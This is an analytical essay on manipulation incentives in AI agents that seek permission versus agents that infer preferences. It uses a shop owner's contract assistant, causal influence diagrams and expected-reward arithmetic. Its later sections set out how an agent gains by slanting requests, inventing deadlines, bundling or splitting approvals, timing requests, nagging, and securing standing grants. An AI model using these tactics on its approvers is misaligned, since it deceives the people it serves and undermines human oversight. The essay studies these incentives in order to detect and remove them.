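# Manipulation incentives in agents that ask permission and agents that infer preferences

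## Agents that ask and agents that infer

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person. It may send messages, buy things, change settings or sign contracts, often in long runs of steps that nobody reviews one by one. It needs a way to find out what it may do. It can ask permission by proposing an action and going ahead only if a person says yes. Or it can infer what the person wants from her choices, clicks, ratings and corrections, and act on that estimate without asking.

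In both designs, the agent's results depend on the person's state of mind. An agent that needs permission does better with people who readily say yes, and an agent scored on people's reactions does better with people who are easy to please. Either agent may therefore gain by shaping the person, and some ways of doing so are manipulative. Anyone building or judging such an agent needs to know which design gives it the stronger reason to shape the person, and whether a designer can remove that reason.

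A permission-seeking agent may carry out certain actions only after a person, the approver, has explicitly approved them. Each approval is called a grant. A grant may cover a single action, or it may be a standing grant, which covers a whole class of later actions, as when someone clicks "always allow" and the agent stops asking about actions of that type. In the pure form of this design, nothing else authorises these actions, so the agent must wait for approval even when it is almost certain to get it. A preference-inferring agent acts on its estimate of what the person wants, without needing approval. It holds back only when the estimate is too uncertain or the action looks unwelcome.

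### Dana's contract assistant

Dana, an invented shop owner, rents software for her till, accounts, stock, payroll and mailing list. The contracts end on different dates, suppliers change their prices, and Dana would rather be serving customers. She installs an assistant that reads the invoices, compares suppliers, and can sign, renew, switch or cancel contracts.

Suppose the developer builds the assistant as a permission-seeking agent. It may read and compare freely, but it needs Dana's permission to commit her to anything. When the accounting contract is about to expire, it sends her a request with the proposed supplier, price, term and reason, and she approves or declines. After some weeks, she may give it standing permission to renew anything she already uses, provided the price has not gone up. The developer rewards the assistant for each worthwhile contract change that goes through,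 so a proposal Dana declines earns nothing. The assistant's expected reward from a request is the value of the change multiplied by the chance that she approves it. It can raise this expected reward by improving the proposal or by making Dana more inclined to approve.

The developer could instead build an assistant that infers Dana's preferences and switches and cancels contracts without asking. It infers what she wants from which programs she opens, which plans she picked before it arrived, how she rates its monthly summary, and which of its changes she reverses. Its score rises when she keeps a change and rates it well, and falls when she undoes one. Her reactions therefore both tell the assistant what to do and measure how well it did. It can score well by finding contracts that suit her, but also if she comes to like the contracts that are easy to find. For example, all-in-one bundles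 are easy to supply, and a summary that praises them every month might make her fond of them.

Whether an agent asks or infers does not by itself determine its reward. The developer could reward the asking version according to Dana's ratings, for instance, and the size of each version's incentive to manipulate depends a good deal on choices like that one.

### Policy, reward and horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and adjusts itself towards the actions that bring a higher total reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. In Dana's case, the policy determines whether the assistant sends a request today and how it words the request, given the contracts, the calendar and her past answers. The developer writes the reward and training finds the policy, so strategies can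 appear that nobody planned.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the standard objective, which in a shorter notation is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\,\big].$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ for the second, and so on. Each reward depends on the situation at that step, what the agent does, and the situation that follows. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the possible outcomes of following policy $\pi$. In this formula, Dana's trust in the assistant and her opinion of bundles are part of the situation, just as the renewal dates are. An increase in total reward from changing them counts as much as an equal increase from finding a lower price.

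The horizon $H$ is the number of steps whose rewards count. Some designers set a fixed last step, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends for tasks with a known end. Others discount future rewards by a factor between 0 and 1, where a value near 0 produces short-sighted behaviour. If the developer scores Dana's assistant on each contract separately, the assistant gains nothing now from changing her tastes in a way that would only raise its score next spring. If the score covers the whole year, the change may be worth the effort. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) likewise point out that no recommender system can addict a user in one step, but one that optimises over many steps could try. A request and its answer, however, fit within a single step.

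### Learning what Dana wants

The preference-inferring assistant needs a reward that reflects Dana's wishes, but she will not score every invoice. One remedy is a reward model, a second program that learns from people's ratings to predict the score a person would give. Training then steers the policy towards high predicted scores. Developers of chat assistants use this method on a large scale and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, and that training then favours whatever fooled them. If reward comes live from Dana's clicks, it reflects her tastes that day, even if they have changed, whereas a reward model that learned her tastes once, at the start, keeps scoring by the tastes she had then.

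Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour instead of ratings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If Dana keeps paying extra for suppliers who answer the telephone, the algorithm infers that telephone support is worth more to her than the difference in price. Because the definition assumes that her behaviour is optimal, a payroll contract she forgot to cancel looks like one she values.

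*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models preference inference as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In a small example, the two make paperclips and staples. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 gives the person's taste for paperclips, so that $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while 90 paperclips are worth $90\theta$. The robot should therefore make only paperclips when its estimate of $\theta$ is above 5/9, only staples when it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

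Suppose every value of $\theta$ is equally likely beforehand and this person's is 0.51. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more to her than staples. A robot that takes this at face value learns only that $\theta$ exceeds one half, so it estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. She could have made one of each to signal that she has almost no preference, and a robot that understood the signal would have produced a batch worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting optimally in isolation is, in general, a poor way to teach the robot. So a person who knows that an agent learns from her has a reason to behave differently. Dana might cancel a program she rather likes to show the agent that she objects to price rises.

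The robot in this game may also ask questions, since answers improve its estimate, but it doesn't need permission to act. The preference-inferring assistant could ask Dana whether she cares about telephone support, but it could also act without an answer. When the permission-seeking assistant asks her to approve a renewal, her answer changes what it is allowed to do.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that games of this type remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's true reward and not on her feedback. The argument assumes that the person's reward parameters are static, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, so nothing the robot does can alter what she wants. It also assumes that someone can compute the true reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the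 training program had the plan of the finished house and could count the correct blocks. Developers have no such plan of Dana's preferences, so they can't compute her true reward this way.

### Incentive, behaviour and intent

An agent has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise its reward. This incentive is a property of the set-up, so researchers can look for it before training the agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call it an instrumental control incentive when the agent can raise its reward through its effect on a particular variable, such as a person's opinion. Causal diagrams can show where such an incentive is possible.

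An agent's incentive to influence a person does not determine whether it does so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list reasons why an agent may not act on an incentive: too little data, training or capacity, or a training process that settled on another adequate strategy. A language model may also manipulate without any incentive to do so, because the text it learned from contains plenty of manipulation. For example, Dana's assistant might write "last chance" in a request only because the phrase is common in suppliers' emails.

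Intent is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system has intent when it can be understood as planning for how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that researchers do not agree on how to measure this. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage standing, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

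The same test works on Dana's assistant. It sends a request that stresses a deadline, and she feels hurried, approves, and sleeps badly. If a plain request were certain to get her approval, it would serve the assistant equally well, so the assistant intended the approval. A plain request would also serve equally well if it were certain to make her feel just as hurried and the hurry led her to approve, so the assistant intended the hurry as a means. A guarantee that she would sleep badly after a plain request would not make that request more useful to the assistant, so the bad night was a side effect. The test doesn't require a view on whether the assistant has a mind, but it does require a tester who can vary the circumstances and observe whether the assistant's choice changes, which takes more than reading its messages.

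### Influence and manipulation

Influence is any effect, good or bad, that the agent has on what a person believes, wants or does, so every request is influence. When the assistant asks Dana to approve a renewal, it draws her attention to the contract and usually changes what happens next, which is the purpose of asking. A request that states the price and the drawbacks and leaves her free to decline is legitimate influence.

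Manipulation is influence that works by misleading or exploiting the person instead of informing them. Philosophers disagree about exactly where the line is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish manipulation by its covertness. If someone knows about the influence, they are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Yet the tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include continual nagging, which is hardly covert. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper argues that this account fails too. An assistant that sends Dana the same request every morning until she gives in hides nothing and need not trick her about anything. Many people would still call that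 manipulation, and the case matters for an agent that depends on approvals.

An assistant can also manipulate someone by saying only true things. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that one can keep a person off a plane by telling them about real crashes, and the assistant could steer Dana away from a supplier by mentioning only its real outages. But counting all intentional influence as manipulation would be too broad. It would condemn a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, although people can consent to such influence and often ask for it. An incentive to influence does not distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. If a clear explanation and a scare are equally likely to produce a yes, a reward for getting permission favours them equally.

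### Why study the pure forms

Most deployed agents mix the two designs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found approval of individual actions in 15, boundaries set by the user in 16 and written policies in 14. None used a model's reading of the user's intent as its safeguard. That count is already out of date, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in its coding agent on several plans, while most of the user's own standing rules stay in force. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicts which permissions a user would grant. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when its confidence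 was high. An agent with such a model could ask only about the doubtful cases. RLHF is also a common step in training the language models inside these agents, so ratings may have shaped how an agent asks, even if it asks before every action.

There are good reasons to combine stated instructions with inferred preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that people express intent more reliably than a model infers it. This is convincing for limits, since a program can check a rule about one folder without interpreting anything, but less so for tastes. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only the choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's decisions on new pairs, against 71% for an agent that saw only the instructions, and two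 observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The gap is small, and instructions gave better predictions for about a quarter of the participants. Still, Dana can state exactly that she will never sign for more than a year, but she would struggle to write down what a friendly supplier is worth to her.

A sensible assistant would ask Dana about new contracts, renew old ones under a standing permission, and learn from her past answers which proposals are worth sending. If that assistant began to pressure her, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was its need for her approval or the ratings. The pure versions separate these two sources, because in the asking version as described, Dana's opinions affect the reward only through her approvals, and the inferring version has no approvals to win.

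## Drawing each design as a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that shows what an agent chooses, what the choice affects, and what the agent's reward depends on. An analyst can draw one before anyone has trained the agent because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, many of the causal relationships follow directly from the design. For example, the developer of Dana's assistant decides what it may do and what earns it a reward. Only the part that runs through Dana requires knowledge of people. The analyst can then apply a simple test to find the variables the agent could gain by influencing.

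### Nodes and arrows

The diagrams have three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node stands for reward and has no outgoing arrows. Structure nodes stand for everything else, such as a price or a person's opinion.

An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) uses a standard example in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. The arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. Intervening on a node can affect only the nodes downstream of it, so triggering the alarm by hand leads to a call but doesn't make a burglar appear.

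An arrow from one node into a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses. Researchers call this an information link and usually draw it as a dotted line. Arrows cannot form a loop, so anything that changes over time, as Dana's tastes may, needs a separate node for each moment.

An arrow is a stronger claim than a correlation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who studies the season, the rain, the sprinkler and how slippery the paving is. A diagram in which rain makes the paving slippery fits the statistics, but so does one with its arrows reversed, in which slippery paving causes rain. Observation alone can't show which is right, but the farmer could hose the paving and see whether it rains. Dana's records are ambiguous in the same way. She may approve confident requests more often than hesitant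 ones only because the assistant writes confidently when the offer is good. An arrow from the wording to her answer means that changing the wording alone would change the answer, which the developer can check by wording the same offer in different ways.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. In the diagram, the posts are the decision, the clicks are the utility, and the user's opinion after reading lies between them. Arrows run from posts to opinion and from opinion to clicks. Another runs directly from posts to clicks, since a post can attract a click without changing the user's opinion. Two more nodes lie upstream, the user's earlier opinion and the system's model of that opinion, which it consults when choosing posts. The designers want posts that match the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's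 clicks easier to predict.

The graph becomes a model once someone specifies, for each node except the decision, how its value depends on the nodes that point to it and on chance. Early in a project, people often have a rough idea of the graph but know very little about the numbers.

### Testing a node

On the account Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if it would benefit from controlling it and its decision can affect it. They describe a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Illness keeps students away, so a magical power to prevent it would help her, but her decision has no effect on illness. Attendance affects the results and depends on her decision, so she can have an incentive to control it. If benefit alone were enough, a chess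 program would, absurdly, always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it had no way to do so.

Everitt and colleagues put both questions into one formula. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable under examination and $U$ the total reward. Let $\mathrm{pa}^D$ be what the agent knows when it decides, and let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the highest expected reward available. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the reward that would follow if $X$ took that value while the agent still made the decision its policy recommends. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in the situation $\mathrm{pa}^D$ if, for every optimal policy,

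$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\big]$$

for some alternative decision $d$.

The term $U_{X_d}$ is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. For the recommender, the inner question is what the user's opinion would have been after seeing, say, apolitical posts. The outer question is how many times a user with that opinion would have clicked on the posts the system actually showed. Comparing this number with the actual clicks isolates the part of the decision's effect that runs through the user's opinion.

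Suppose political posts make readers angry, and that angry readers click on 30 of every 100 political posts while calm readers click on 20. Suppose also that both click on 15 of every 100 apolitical posts. The policy that gets the most clicks shows political posts and gets 30 clicks per 100. If the reader had stayed calm, as they would have with apolitical posts, the same political posts would get 20. The other 10 clicks depend on the reader's anger, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinion.

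The graphical test does not require these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility node. A directed path follows every arrow forwards.

If there is no such path, either the decision can't reach $X$, so $X_d$ is the value $X$ had anyway, or $X$ can't reach the reward, so its value makes no difference. Both sides of the formula are then equal whatever the numbers are. If there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the incentive exists. The decision is 0 or 1, each node along the path copies the node before it, and the reward is the last copy. The best choice is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the reward falls to 0.

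In the recommender's diagram, the user's later opinion and the clicks pass the test. The user's earlier opinion and the system's model of it fail because the posts shown now can't change either one, although the system would benefit from controlling them.

### The assistant that asks

The permission-seeking version of Dana's assistant has found a better accounting contract and now has to word its request to her. Which contract to propose is a separate decision, already settled here. The main line of the diagram is

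$$\text{wording} \to \text{belief} \to \text{approval} \to \text{action carried out} \to \text{reward}.$$

The belief is what Dana thinks about the offer after reading the request, including its price, its drawbacks and how soon she must decide. She approves or declines based on that belief. The remaining arrows follow from the design, in which a declined proposal earns no reward. The true terms of the offer also have an information link to the wording and an arrow to the reward, since the developer rewards only worthwhile changes. Dana's trust in the assistant before the request has an arrow to her belief, because it affects how she reads the message.

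Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analyse a similar structure in *Discovering Agents*, where a human may override an agent's decisions. They place a node between each decision and the state of the world to represent the action that actually takes place. They observe that an agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about how this node works. Similarly, training on approvals rewards an assistant for fitting its requests to the way Dana decides.

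Dana's belief and her approval both lie on the path from the wording to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to influence each. It has no incentive to influence her earlier trust, because a message can't change what she thought before it arrived. That holds only for a single request. The outcome of this request will affect her trust next month, so a diagram of several requests needs a later trust node, downstream of today's wording and upstream of later rewards. The theorem covers one decision at a time, but an analyst can fix a policy for the later requests or treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. Dana's bad night after a rushed approval would be a node with no arrow to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence it. This agrees with the earlier finding that it was a side effect.

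A request is supposed to inform Dana, so the path through her belief is intended. Suppose she approves 40 of every 100 bare requests that give only a supplier's name, 70 of every 100 that state the price, term and drawbacks, and 85 of every 100 that add a false deadline. If the developer blocks every false statement, the assistant's best choice is the informative request. If Dana had only the belief that a bare request would have given her, she would approve 40 times instead of 70. By the definition, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her belief, although all it can do is inform her. If the developer removes the block, the best choice becomes the request with the false deadline, but the diagram stays the same.

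Adding more nodes does not solve this. An analyst could include the accuracy of Dana's belief, which depends on what she believes and on the true terms. No arrow runs from accuracy to the reward, so the test finds no incentive on it, which means that the assistant earns nothing for keeping her belief accurate. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable has practical meaning only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Here the belief is such a proxy, because a false deadline that raises approvals also makes Dana's belief less accurate. The arrows don't show whether the assistant is informing Dana or distorting her belief. To tell, the analyst has to know what each wording leads her to believe and compare it with the facts.

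Question-answering systems have a related problem, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse with the same kind of diagram. Such a system earns reward when its answer proves correct. If people trust it and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and make the prediction come true. The path from answer to world to reward may give the system an incentive to make its predictions come true.

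One proposed remedy is to toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system receives zero reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system's reward depends on how well the answer matches what happens. Either way, the path from the answer through its readers to the reward is missing a link. This works because events reveal the correct answer even when nobody has read the system's. It wouldn't work for Dana's approval, because she has to read a request before she can approve it.

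### The assistant that infers

For the preference-inferring version, let the decision be everything the assistant does in one month, including which contracts it switches and what it writes in the monthly summary. The main line is

$$\text{action} \to \text{preferences} \to \text{reactions} \to \text{reward}.$$

The preferences are what Dana likes after a month with those contracts and that summary. Her reactions are the changes she keeps, the ones she reverses and the ratings she gives. Another arrow runs directly from the action to her reactions, because a cheaper contract can please her without changing her tastes. Her preferences before the month also influence her later ones. The diagram has the same structure as the recommender's, with the assistant's action in place of posts, preferences in place of opinion and reactions in place of clicks.

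Dana's reactions also feed the assistant's next estimate of what she wants. Since a diagram can't contain loops, this takes two months to draw:

$$\text{action}_1 \to \text{reactions}_1 \to \text{estimate}_2 \to \text{action}_2 \to \text{reactions}_2 \to \text{reward}_2.$$

The arrow from the estimate to the second action is an information link. To analyse the first action, the analyst fixes a policy for the second month, leaving only the first decision open.

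This table gives the results for the nodes that stand for Dana, taking one request or one month at a time.

| Version | Node | Can the decision affect it? | Can it affect the reward? | Is an incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Trust before the request | No | Yes | No |
| Asks | Belief about the offer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks | Approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers | Preferences before the month | No | Yes | No |
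| Infers | Preferences afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers | Reactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both diagrams therefore contain a path through Dana's mind to the reward. If the score covers several months, the inferring version has a further path, because a change in her tastes in the first month still affects her reactions in the second. Influencing her tastes to raise the later reward would be user tampering. If only the current month counts, the shorter path remains as long as the summary can shift her tastes before she rates it.

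The assistant's estimate also passes the test in the two-month diagram, even though it isn't part of Dana, so the assistant may gain by influencing what it learns. This incentive is as ambiguous as the one on Dana's belief. The assistant could try a supplier with telephone support to find out whether Dana values that support, or it could choose actions that produce a flattering but misleading estimate.

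In the asking diagram, every path from the wording to the reward runs through Dana's belief, so if the developer cut that link, the requests would inform nobody. In the inferring diagram, the direct arrow from action to reactions bypasses her preferences. A developer could in principle remove the incentive to change her tastes, for example by rewarding predicted reactions instead of real ones, and still reward the assistant for finding contracts she likes. This difference doesn't show which incentive is larger.

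### From a possible incentive to an actual one

A directed path shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, not that the actual numbers do. Suppose Dana approves any renewal at last year's price without reading the message, but studies every proposal to switch supplier. The assistant has no incentive to influence her beliefs about renewals but may have one to influence her beliefs about switches. Both cases have the same diagram, which is why the definition refers to a particular situation $\mathrm{pa}^D$.

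Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can overestimate incentives. They cite a related 1995 result by Christopher Meek, that almost all probability distributions show the statistical dependence a graph permits, and expect that it could be adapted to incentives. A developer should not rely on this too heavily, because simple habits like Dana's produce the exceptions, and the "almost all" cases include incentives too small to matter.

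The test also can't compare the strength of different incentives, as Everitt and colleagues note. In the recommender example, it would give the same result whether anger added ten clicks per hundred posts or one click per million. It can't show whether Dana's assistant has a stronger incentive to influence her when it asks or when it infers.

The definition also concerns optimal policies, while training usually finds suboptimal ones, so an agent may not act on an incentive it has. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent.

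The diagram also depends on what counts as the agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat wired to a heater that someone converts to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, though a designer who had known about the change would have built it differently. A policy that no longer learns is like the thermostat, so they generally count the training process as the agent, rather than the finished policy alone. Suppose the developer trains Dana's assistant on simulated customers and then stops its learning. The belief node in the training diagram stands for what those customers believed. In Dana's shop, the assistant will use whatever wording worked on them, whether or not it works on her.

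### Choosing the nodes

The test covers only the nodes the analyst has drawn. Daily nagging, for example, could win Dana's approval without changing her belief about the offer. To capture this, the diagram needs a node for her irritation, with an arrow into it from the assistant's choice of how often to ask and an arrow from it to her approval. An analyst who draws only her belief may check every request for false statements and miss the nagging. The approval node would still pass the test, but it wouldn't show how the assistant got her approval.

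Drawing the parts of a system instead of the whole can also hide an incentive. Kenton and colleagues examine a common training design called actor-critic, in which one program, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. Together they steer the world towards reward. The critic's goal, however, is accurate prediction. In a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, neither the state of the world nor the real reward lies on a path from its prediction to its goal, so the test finds no incentive to influence them. A coarser diagram with a single agent, whose action affects the state and through it the reward, shows the incentive.

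Dana's assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose one component drafts requests and is scored on how likely she is predicted to approve them, while another makes those predictions and is scored on their accuracy. If the developer draws a separate diagram for each component, there might be no path through Dana's belief in either one. The developer should therefore start with a diagram of the whole system, in which the request sent to Dana affects what she believes and whether she approves.

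Different systems can have the same causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a user model predicts. Everitt and colleagues had judged that this design creates no incentive to influence the user's opinion. But if the developer fitted the model to past users whose opinions had already shifted in response to posts, the reward depends on how posts shift opinions, and so will the policy that training produces. A model that predicts only how the user would respond with their original opinions avoids this, though the ordinary diagram is the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only when the rule governing each structure or utility node is independent of the rules governing the others.

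They also suggest how to check for such hidden dependence. An agent that is systematically trying to influence something would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The developer of Dana's assistant could train it once with simulated approvers who respond to deadlines and once with simulated approvers who ignore them. If invented deadlines appear only in the first run, training has taught the assistant to use them to win approvals.

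## Working out what an agent gains by influencing the approver

The causal diagram shows that the asking assistant may gain by influencing Dana, but not how much. To work that out, an analyst needs to know the reward for an action that goes ahead, how much the influence raises the chance of approval, and how much reward the agent gives up to exert it.

### One slanted request

A plain request gives Dana the facts she needs to decide. A slanted request omits, exaggerates or distorts some of them to make a yes more likely. Let $V$ be the agent's reward if the action goes ahead, $p$ the chance that Dana approves a plain request, $p_s$ the chance that she approves a slanted one, and $c$ the cost of slanting. A declined request earns nothing, so a plain request earns $pV$ on average and a slanted one earns $p_sV - c$. Slanting pays when

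$$(p_s - p)\,V > c.$$

Suppose the assistant proposes moving Dana's payroll to a new supplier. The developer counts any switch to a lower monthly price as worthwhile, which this one is, so the assistant earns 10 points if it goes through. Dana is warier about payroll than about accounting software, and approves only 40 of every 100 plain requests of this kind. She would approve 70 of every 100 if the message left out the supplier's fee for correcting a payslip. Slanting the request this way loses the assistant 1 point on average, because the developer checks one request in twenty and deducts 20 points for a misleading one. The assistant's expected reward is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ points for the plain request and $0.7 \times 10 - 1 = 6$ points for the slanted one, so it gains 2 points by slanting.

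The extra approvals are worth 3 points per request, so at this rate of checking the developer would have to deduct more than 60 points to make slanting a net loss. The assistant could also raise Dana's approval rate to 70% by finding a better supplier. But if the search reduces its reward by 2 points, it gains only 1 point, and slanting still gains it more.

### Different approvers

If Dana approved 95% of plain requests, slanting could add at most 5 percentage points, worth 0.5, which is less than its cost of 1. With these costs and rewards, slanting isn't worthwhile once she approves more than 90% of plain requests. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) makes the more general point that someone who would already choose the action based on what she knows needs no persuasion.

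An agent can gain more by influencing an approver who declines most requests. If Dana approved only 10% of plain requests, perfect slanting would be worth up to 9 before costs. How much of that the assistant could gain depends on how easily it can mislead her, which is separate from how strict she is. If she checks every claim against the supplier's own price list and the slant changes none of her answers, the assistant loses 1. But a careful approver who can be misled gives the agent more reason to mislead her than a careless one does. Carelessness still isn't safe, because a careless approver lets bad proposals through without any slanting. Whether real approvers accept closer to 40% or 95% of plain requests would have to be measured.

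Dana might also expect slanting and discount what she reads. Economists study this case as Bayesian persuasion, in which one party chooses what evidence another will see. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) retells an example by Kamenica and Gentzkow, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. One defendant in three is guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for slightly under half of the innocent ones, and reports the result honestly. Whenever it points to guilt, the defendant is slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent, so the judge convicts. She convicts almost two thirds of all defendants, although she knows exactly how the investigation works. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) adds that she knows its purpose is to maximise convictions.

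The assistant could treat Dana in the same way. Suppose 40 of every 100 payroll offers would suit her, and a bad switch costs her as much as a good one gains. If she knew everything, she would approve only those 40. The assistant compares only first-year prices and truthfully reports that 79 offers are cheaper than her current contract in the first year. These are the 40 suitable offers and 39 unsuitable ones whose prices rise later. If Dana has nothing else to go on, her best response is to approve all 79, because slightly more than half of them suit her. She ends up with 40 good switches and 39 bad ones, which is hardly better than declining everything. Doubting the assistant doesn't help her, but requiring it to compare three-year costs would.

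The effect also occurs when reports have no fixed form. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a language model writes the prosecutor's complaints in ordinary prose. It presents the evidence fairly in some complaints, but conceals facts and selects ambiguous evidence in others. The judge can't tell which kind she is reading, and her best policy is to trust them all.

### Standing grants

The assistant can gain much more from slanting a request when one answer covers many actions. Suppose it asks Dana for standing permission to switch suppliers whenever it finds a lower price. With that grant, it earns 10 from each later switch, 6 more than the average of 4 from a plain request. If slanting raises the chance of a standing grant by 0.3, the expected gain is $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$ for each later contract. With one contract a month for 12 months, this comes to 21.6, or 20.6 after subtracting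 1 for the slanting itself, compared with a gain of 2 from slanting an ordinary request.

The comparison assumes that the assistant would otherwise send plain requests. If it would slant them anyway, each would earn 6, so the grant would add only 4 per contract, and slanting the request for the grant would gain 13.4 over the year instead of 20.6. If Dana withdrew the grant after three months, the gain would fall from 20.6 to 4.4.

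An agent can gain from slanting a request for a standing grant even if the slant barely raises the chance of approval. Slanting an ordinary request is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 10 percentage points, but for a standing grant about 1.4 percentage points is enough. If the developer checks one request in twenty in both cases, the deduction needed to deter slanting must exceed 60 points for an ordinary request and 432 points for a standing grant.

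The agent gains by misleading even a Dana who approves 95% of plain requests. Later switches would earn an average of 9.5 without the grant and 10 with it, a difference of only 0.5 per contract. But raising the chance of the grant by 0.3 is worth 1.8 over the year, and slanting the request gains 0.8 overall.

These gains exist only if the agent's horizon includes the later contracts. If the developer scores each contract separately, a standing grant adds nothing to the agent's incentive to influence the approver.

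There are still good reasons to offer standing grants. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate, where an agent must stop for a person's decision. Rules block some actions and automatically allow low-risk ones, and only the rest go to a person. If too many requests reach her, she develops approval fatigue and clicks yes by reflex. The allow rules reduce the number of requests, but an agent may have a strong reason to influence the decision to add each new rule.

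### Other ways to get the action through

The gain rule applies to anything that raises the chance that the action goes ahead, including many options that involve no misleading wording. For example, the assistant can choose when to ask. If Dana approves 60% of plain requests when the shop is full on a Saturday afternoon, waiting until then to make the same payroll request raises its value from 4 to 6.

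The assistant can also bundle requests. Dana approves 95% of renewals for the till software, because the shop can't trade without it. If a renewal also earns the assistant 10, sending the renewal and the payroll switch separately earns $9.5 + 4 = 13.5$ on average. If she approves a combined request 80% of the time, the assistant earns an average of 16. She may not want the new payroll supplier, but she can't decline it without also declining the till software renewal.

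The agent can also split the switch into steps that each look minor: open a free account with the new supplier, copy the staff records across, and let the old contract lapse. If she approves each step 90% of the time, the whole switch goes through 73% of the time. Huang and Zhou warn about actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and recommend limits on an agent's total reach, such as budget caps, as well as the approval gate.

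Repeated asking works because the assistant needs only one yes and can ask again after each no. If each answer were an independent draw with a 40% chance of approval, three requests would produce at least one yes 78% of the time. Dana's answers won't be independent, since she may become more suspicious with each message or may give in. If each request lowers the assistant's payoff by 1, it gains by asking again as long as the chance of a yes stays above 10%.

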